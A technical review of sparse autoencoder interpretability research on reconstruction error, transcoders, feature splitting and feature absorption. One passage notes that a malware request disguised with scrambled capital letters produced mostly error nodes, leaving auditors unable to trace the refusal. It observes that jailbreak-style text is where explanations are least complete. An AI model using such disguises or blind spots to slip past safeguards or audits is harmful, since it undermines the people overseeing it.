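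It is easy to do worse than a random direction, however. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the massive activations are an extreme example. A random direction lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, so there has been little reason for later layers to become sensitive to it.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a baseline from artificial activations that resemble real ones. They drew two from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and used the difference between them as the direction of the perturbation. Using the difference between two real activations gave almost the same result. An earlier baseline had moved the original activation towards another one, but that partly subtracts the original, which does a lot of damage by itself and makes any SAE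 look good in comparison.

The new baselines closed most of the gap that Gurnee found. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values caused nearly the same KL divergence as the artificial perturbations, but the match was looser at other layers.

The error is therefore not unusually harmful for its size, but it does about as much harm as a step of the same length along a direction in which real activations differ. If activations are sums of features, such a direction is a mixture of true feature directions, so this result counts against the idea that the error is noise the model ignores. The new baseline also weakens some evidence in favour of latents. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the decoder directions of latents that were not active in the text. These moves always changed the predictions more than moves in random directions did, but whether they changed them more than the new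 baseline did depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

### The predictable and the unpredictable half

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation, which divides the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

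Two simple cases show why the split is informative. If a feature has no latent and its direction is perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned, the error always contains the activation's whole component along that direction, which a fixed matrix can compute from $x$. If the feature has a latent that outputs zero below a threshold of 1, the feature leaves an error of 0.5 at strength 0.5 and no error at strength 2. A fixed matrix can't reproduce this pattern, because if it predicts an error of 0.5 at strength 0.5, it must predict an error of 2 at strength 2.

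Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, typically about half. The linear part of the error does more than correct for shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the linear part only corrected for this, its cosine similarity with the activation would be 1, and it was around 0.5.

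In the middle layers, with L0 fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same as a share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, though Engels and colleagues had few SAEs to compare there. Allowing more latents to be active also reduced the nonlinear part. Larger SAEs also do badly on most of the tokens that smaller SAEs reconstruct badly.

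To interpret this, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or some unknown structure. The error would then have three sources:

- features that have no latent
- the dense remainder
- mistakes about features that do have a latent, such as a wrong value or a slightly wrong direction

They argue that the linear part comes mostly from missing features and the dense remainder, and the nonlinear part mostly from mistakes. They checked this on artificial data, treating reconstructions as activations and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with noise added to the input to imitate it, and their estimate of the mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with noise added to the output to imitate them. The method failed on sums of random vectors, though, so it depends on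 the artificial data resembling a real dictionary.

They also trained new SAEs on each part separately, using an SAE error whose linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automatic interpretability. Both differences are consistent with the linear part containing more undiscovered features, but they are small. The SAE for the linear part also left more than half of the variance unexplained, so it is weak evidence that this part contains many clean concepts.

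Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. If the nonlinear part does stay constant as the dictionary widens, some of the damage to the model's predictions will remain at any width. Their fitted curve for the total error also levels off above the size of the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain too. This leveling off agrees with the floor that Gao and colleagues extrapolated from their scaling laws.

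If the nonlinear part came mainly from a weak encoder that picks the wrong latents, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for good latents separately for each activation, and kept L0 the same. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the encoder is unlikely to be the main cause. The remaining possible causes are the limit on active latents, errors in the decoder directions, and some activations not being sums of single directions.

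### Circles, curves and other shapes

A latent with a single direction suits a concept that is either absent or present to some degree, but works less well for a concept with several related values that the model arranges in a shape.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at the far right. Neighbouring days are then about 51 degrees apart, and "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees. An SAE could learn one latent for each day and reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a person reading the list of latents would see seven separate concepts and would have to compare the decoder directions to discover the cycle. The SAE could instead learn four latents that point right, up, left and down. This would also give a perfect reconstruction, with at most two latents active for any day, but the latent pointing right would fire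 on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and none of the four would represent a single day. The sparsity penalty favours the seven latents because only one of them is active for each day.

If the model also uses points between the days, for example to represent the early hours of Tuesday, a dictionary with one latent per day works less well. A point halfway between two days is 26 degrees from the nearest latent, which on its own leaves 19% of the point's squared length unexplained. The SAE can activate two latents together or learn extra ones for the points in between, and it could keep adding them indefinitely.

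An SAE is also more likely to drop a faint feature if the feature is spread over two dimensions. With the penalty of λ = 0.4 from the first worked example, activating a latent lowers the loss only when the activation extends more than 0.2 along the latent's direction. A feature of strength 0.25 that points along a latent therefore activates that latent, but one of the same strength that points halfway between two perpendicular latents extends only 0.18 along each. The best code then leaves both latents at zero, and the whole feature ends up in the error.

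Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found such shapes. It found circular representations in Mistral and Llama, two families of open models, and, in small recurrent networks, "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. Neither finding shows how much of a typical SAE's error comes from such features.

Some evidence also suggests that latents leave out how features combine. When researchers move one of GPT-2's activations a short distance, the predictions hardly change until the activation leaves the surrounding region, or plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents, copying the statistics of real ones. These resembled real activations more than simpler imitations did, but they had no plateaus around them. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the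 model's activations cannot be explained simply as "bags of SAE latents".

### Error nodes in explanations of a computation

The error also makes it harder to use latents to explain how a model reaches an answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trace which latents cause a particular behavior, such as choosing "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". They write every activation as its latents plus its error, which leaves the model's computation unchanged, and treat each latent and each error vector as a node in a graph. They estimate how much the model's preference between the two verbs would change if one node took the value it has on the other sentence, and keep the nodes with the largest effects.

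To score a circuit made of autoencoder features, researchers set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the full model's performance remains. On verb agreement, about 100 nodes kept most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 kept most of it in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to keep half.

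This comparison makes the latents look better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the nodes are error nodes. Each error node is a whole vector, with as many numbers as the activation itself, and nobody knows what it represents. When the residual stream's error nodes were removed, the model's performance collapsed, and adding more latents to the circuit did not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the MLP and attention layers harmed performance less.

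*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary follow-up on Gemma-2-2B published on the Alignment Forum, confirmed that removing the residual-stream error nodes destroys the circuit's performance. It also found that restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers repairs the damage completely, so the errors seem to matter because those latents depend on them. One explanation is that several layers build a feature together, and the SAEs at the earlier of those layers have no latent for the partly built feature. Another is that later layers fail when they receive an activation unlike any that occurred in training. But inserting the error from the other sentence also pushes the model towards the other verb, so the error must carry some information about the particular sentence.

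The follow-up also found that the average score can mislead. The score is a ratio that becomes unstable on sentences where the model itself is unsure of the verb. Removing those sentences lowered the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. The follow-up chose nodes with a method that takes less computation than the one Marks and colleagues used, so these results don't show that their scores were too high.

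### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes what a layer holds, which makes it hard to use for tracing a computation. An MLP sits between one SAE and the next, and its effect on any latent depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active latents. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

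Anthropic's researchers extended the idea to whole models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the latent values at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

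Replacing every MLP output with these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps only the attention layers of the original. With 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because easier tokens would have raised the rate without showing much. The rate was higher than for transcoders trained one layer at a time, and it rose with the number of latents. But the replacement still chose a different token on half the prompts, so it cannot fully explain the original.

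Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time with a local replacement model, which adds back the error at every layer and token and holds the attention patterns fixed. Its output matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it. The resulting graph connects the input tokens to the answer through latents and error nodes. No arrows lead into an error node, so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one.

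Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through error. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from latents or input tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. It defines the replacement score as the share of paths from the input tokens to the answer that pass only through latents. The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input to every node is free of error, only 64% of two-step paths and 41% of four-step paths are.

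In one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37, probably because their paths are longer. In another example, paths averaged 3.7 steps with the per-layer version and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

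Some figures from 2026 are higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are small models, and a replacement score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the influence is still attributed to error. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. That study used its own task prompts and did not filter out easy tokens, so its figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 50%.

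Averages also hide how much is left out on the prompts that matter most for safety. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like it in training. People trying to get around a model's safeguards have a reason to write unusual text, so the explanations may be least complete for the prompts an auditor most needs to understand.

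Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it also cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another, and the scores do not count this gap as error. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a latent had fired on that option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

A graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and comparing the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the disagreement grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

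*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a cross-layer transcoder on a network small enough to check. The network has two layers and outputs "true" when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second combines them. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any latent in the second layer. It had instead learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one latent for each of the four inputs that give "true". Training favours such shortcuts because letting an active latent also write to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty.

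The post also looks for signs of this in language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders spread them evenly. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the answer came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits of either model.

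## What happens to a feature when the dictionary gets larger?

A larger dictionary can add latents for features that had none, but it also changes the latents found in a smaller dictionary, often by replacing one latent with several narrower ones. This is harmless if larger dictionaries describe the same features in more detail, because researchers can then choose how much detail they want. But if each size divides up the activations differently, there seems to be little reason to treat any one dictionary as the list of the model's features.

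### Feature splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents can replace a single latent from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their main example is base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In their dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent seemed to fire on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

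One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. The model's tokenizer would merge two digits in a row into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The team saw no obvious pattern in the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode readable text.

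Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would then have one latent for each cluster and so summarise the larger one, which would make finding the exact number of features less important.

If a larger dictionary only describes the same concepts in finer detail, the latents that replace a general one should together cover the same cases, and each should be a narrower version of only one general latent. The larger dictionary should not contain concepts that the smaller one lacks entirely, because then the smaller one would be incomplete as well as coarse. Splitting should also stop once the latents match the model's own features.

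The 2023 results already cast some doubt on this account. When Bricken and colleagues traced three latents for technical writing through larger dictionaries, they found that latents merged as well as split. They also noted that if some features are curved, there may be no finite list of single directions that describes them uniquely, which might explain why splitting continued.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

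Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the picture more systematically. They define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that a unit does not break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which works because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. Latents from two SAEs trained on the same activations can therefore contribute to one reconstruction:

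$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in \text{small}} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in \text{large}} z'_j d'_j$$

Here $z$ and $d$ are the values and decoder directions of the latents chosen from each SAE, and $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' constant terms. If inserting a latent from the larger SAE reduces the squared error, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the stitched SAE's reconstruction includes some of the same information twice.

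Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used a rule of thumb based on how similar each decoder direction in the larger SAE was to its closest match in the smaller one. In GPT-2 small, latents whose closest match had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they called these novel latents. They called the rest reconstruction latents, and these mostly duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. For two SAEs from Gemma Scope, the threshold was 0.4, so the share of latents that count as novel depends partly on which SAEs are compared.

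Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. Adding those 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. Moving to the larger SAE reduced it by 18%, so roughly half of the gain came from new information. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Between SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match, so random variation between training runs cannot explain most of the 657.

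Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents from the two SAEs with a similarity above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole, because simply adding the reconstruction latents would have counted the same information twice. The swaps usually lowered L0, so the larger SAE described similar information with fewer active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear, because the paper's main text reports an average improvement but its appendix reports that swaps generally raised the error. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, the researchers could move step by step from a width of 768 to 12,288.

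The smaller SAEs are therefore missing some concepts, not just representing them coarsely. Some latents in a larger SAE also closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, which would not happen if each were a narrower version of a single general latent. Leask and colleagues suspected that these were combinations of the smaller SAE's latents.

### Why one latent for "blue square" costs less than two

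Leask and colleagues illustrate how the incentive for sparsity can lead a larger dictionary to combine features. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two latents are active on every input. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly.

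The sparsity penalty is lower when each of the nine combinations has its own latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents would each have the value 1, while a combined latent, pointing halfway between them, would have the value √2, or 1.41. With λ = 0.4, as in the earlier examples, the loss is 0.80 for the separate latents and 0.57 for the combined one, ignoring the small gain from shrinking the values. A penalty that counts active latents would increase the ratio to 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, a "blue square" latent takes up one of the k places instead of two, which leaves a place for another latent.

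An ordinary encoder can compute the combined latent. The latent's direction has a dot product of 1.41 with a blue square, 0.71 with a blue circle or a red square, and 0 with a red circle, so a negative bias can keep it inactive on everything except blue squares.

With 20 colours and 20 shapes, a dictionary needs 40 latents to represent each colour and shape separately and 400 to represent every combination, so only a wide dictionary has room for the combinations. As the dictionary widens, latents for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" replace the one for "blue". This looks like feature splitting, but the new latents contain no new information. Combinations also replace "square", so "blue square" comes from two general latents, "blue" and "square".

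A combined latent can also reflect a combination that the model itself represents. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. If a model had only separate features for "the" and for physics, its prediction would add together the words that tend to follow "the" and the words that are common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. Bricken and colleagues thought the penalty might push SAEs too far towards combinations, but that models probably hold some of them. The SAE's loss rewards a combined latent whether or not the model holds the combination, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

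### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. If the original latents were indivisible, it should be hard to rebuild their directions from a few shared parts.

One of the original latents fires on Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It rebuilt the direction of a rugby latent from meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others. For the Android operating system latent, it used meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

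Leask and colleagues tested whether such breakdowns were meaningful by giving a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asking it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their closest matches from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made its reconstructions only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large SAEs are combinations of latents from smaller ones, and that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features.

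The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its latents missed nearly half of what distinguishes the original ones. The directions may also overlap for another reason. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features end up close together when they lead the model to make similar predictions. If so, a model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies near the one for scientists, and a meta-SAE would still find "scientist" in it.

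Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Latents spent on curved features

The days of the week showed how an SAE can keep adding latents to a circle. Those latents take up places that could have gone to features the dictionary lacks. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this becomes a serious problem. They call a curved feature like this one a feature manifold. They treat the width $N$ as a budget and look for the way of dividing it that minimises the expected loss:

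$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss remaining on that feature. The formula assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues make these assumptions for convenience, although they are violated by overlapping directions and by feature absorption (when a general latent fails to fire where a specific one does).

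A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, which lowers its loss from 1 to λ, and further latents don't help. If all features are like this, a dictionary of N latents has the lowest loss when it gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and a larger dictionary always finds new ones. On a curved feature, however, every extra latent may lower the loss a little. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens and another latent lowers its loss by 0.001, which is an average of 0.0001 per token. If λ is 0.4, a latent for a new feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens lowers the loss by 0.6 each time the feature occurs, but by an average of only 0.000006 per token. Training would therefore favour adding another latent for the circle.

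The number of features a larger dictionary finds depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the feature gets n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. Even one curved feature can take up most of the latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues where only the most common feature was curved and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features and used all its other latents on the curved one.

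To see whether real SAEs might behave this way, they trained small ones on artificial shapes. When the points lay on a hollow sphere, so that the feature always had the same strength, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres before the loss levelled off, and β was about 0.05 for six to eight dimensions. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. For a circle, that means four latents, pointing right, up, left and down.

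This is likely because a latent with a fixed threshold cannot cover a narrow arc at every strength. If it fires when the activation extends more than 0.9 along its direction, it covers 26 degrees on either side at strength 1 and 63 degrees at strength 2, and does not fire at strength 0.5. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the worry. The result is only partly reassuring for interpretability, because that arrangement hides the individual days.

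The evidence on whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime is inconclusive, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. Latents crowded onto one curved feature should have very similar decoder directions, but few latents in Gemma Scope SAEs had a near-duplicate. In one of those SAEs, they examined the few with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and the neighbour was always dead. They also tried to estimate α from how often the latents fire, and interpreted slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate is weak evidence.

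### A theory in which features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger dictionaries converge on something stable. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, each with a non-negative strength, and that no two different sums of this kind give nearly the same activation. They call the directions on this list atomic features.

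The first theorem gives conditions under which the list is unique. If every combination of K features occurs and the strengths vary freely, any dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly needs at least K active latents, and one with fewer than M latents in total must sometimes use at least 2K.

The theorem doesn't cover the blue-square dictionary, which reconstructs everything with one active latent instead of two, because both strengths were fixed at 1. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.25, a single latent pointing halfway between them leaves a squared error of 0.28. With λ = 0.4, its total loss is 0.63, against 0.50 for two separate latents. Combined latents are therefore more useful when the two strengths vary together than when they vary independently.

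The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries too small to hold all the atomic features. Under this theorem, an SAE with K active latents and a nearly optimal error will have a latent for every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that rank below the m-th, where m is the SAE's width. The theorem also requires that no feature always occurs together with another.

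The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so it is a shrinking share of the dictionary. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered many more features than the guaranteed number. A third theorem extends the principle to families in which a general feature is always present when a specific one is. It shows that a large enough SAE will have latents that fire on the same inputs as each feature in the family. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published machine-checked proofs.

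They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for searching or comparing texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and allowed 32 to 128 of them to be active, with more in the wider SAEs.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues compared decoder directions and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini's embedding model and 69.4% of those for Nvidia's Nemotron model had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they fired instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

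SAEs trained on different datasets should also share the features that are common in both. Across pairs of datasets, 26% to 59% of SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, and typically about 1%.

One surprising prediction is that general latents lost to splitting will return in still larger dictionaries. Suppose a model has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent for all three, an SAE learns something close to "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. Peng and colleagues found an example among the Gemini model's latents for words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which the best "a" latent fired.

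| SAE width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Across three hierarchies (letters, places and species), SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best on average at detecting both general and specific categories. But when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared. This suggests that the main cause of the splitting was having too few active latents, rather than too small a dictionary.

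### How far the theory answers the stitching and meta-SAE results

The two results appear to conflict partly because they measure different things. Leask and colleagues counted how many latents in a larger SAE are new, while Peng and colleagues counted how many latents in a smaller SAE survive in a larger one. Both numbers can be high. The theory also predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, because they should lack the rarer features.

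Researchers disagree about which latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a large SAE into parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, writing the directions of small SAEs as sums of directions from their largest SAE. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. But Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's latents as proxies for atomic features, so their result cannot show that those latents are indivisible. Neither decomposition tests which units the language model uses in its computation.

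The theory could explain the Einstein latent, since an SAE with too few active latents can combine features to use fewer of them. This is plausible because L0 stayed at about 35 to 44 in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs while the width grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues also found that the directions of their latents for words beginning with "a" became nearly perpendicular in the largest Gemini SAE, with the median cosine similarity falling from 0.144 at a width of about 33,000 to 0.008 at 131,072. If this held generally, the clusters that Bricken and colleagues took for a property of the model would mostly result from dictionaries that were too small.

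The persistence figures based on cosine similarity are weaker evidence than they look. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular features, a "blue square" latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept it as a match for "blue". Comparing when latents fire is a better test. If three colours and three shapes are combined equally often, "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5, and the test would reject the match. Under this test, around 60% to 66% of the latents in a fairly small dictionary still persist. This is good evidence that many common features survive when the dictionary gets larger, although about a third or more of the latents do not.

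The tests also used embedding models, which produce one vector per text, whereas Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream at each token. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step. The theory would challenge the meta-SAE result much more strongly if latents no longer decomposed into the same kinds of pieces in GPT-2 SAEs with more latents active at once.

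## Why does a latent for a general concept stay silent on clear examples of it?

A latent for a general concept can fail to fire on many examples of it. In one of Peng and colleagues' SAEs, for example, the best latent for words beginning with "a" missed most of those beginning with "ab". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that in language models, a general latent often fails to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. They called this problem "feature absorption".

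### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to get an independent list of the words a latent should activate on, because a word's first letter is indisputable. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another, such as "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that last word, as a reference for the SAE.

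For each letter, they looked for the latent that best matched the probe in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Usually one or two latents stood out. They scored these latents by precision (the share of firings that are correct), recall (the share of true cases on which the latent fires) and F1, which combines the two. No SAE matched the probe's F1. The latents were precise but missed many words when L0 was low, and caught most words but also fired on wrong ones when L0 was high.

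In one SAE at layer 3, a latent appears to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent normally would.

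Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model uses this contribution. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that a reader of the dictionary would label as representing only that word.

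This is a worse problem than ordinary feature splitting. In another of the SAEs, for example, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with an uppercase "L", but both are easy to find and together they cover the letter. The "starts with S" latent, however, looks complete by itself, and its exceptions follow no pattern a reader could guess.

### Why training rewards the gap

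Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Most words that start with S have the activation p, and "short" has the activation p + c. The direction c never occurs without p. An SAE with two latents can represent this in two ways:

| Dictionary | Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Value on p | Value on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
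| Accurate | "starts with S" | p | p | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate | "short" | c | c | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing | "starts with S" | p − c | p | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing | "short" | √2 c | (p + c)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly. On "short", the accurate dictionary has an L0 of 2 and latent values that add up to 2, while the absorbing dictionary has an L0 of 1 and a sum of 1.41. With λ = 0.4, the smaller sum lowers the loss on that word from 0.80 to 0.57, as it did for "blue square". Absorption needs no extra latents, unlike the combinations of colour and shape, since both dictionaries in the table have two.

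Training can also move from one to the other gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe partial absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1, where the "starts with S" encoder is p − δc and the "short" decoder points along c + δp. With decoder columns of length 1, the latent values on "short" add up to

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, provided that the specific feature ever occurs.

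Results on artificial data were consistent with this explanation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another did, the latents for those two features showed absorption, while the other two latents stayed correct.

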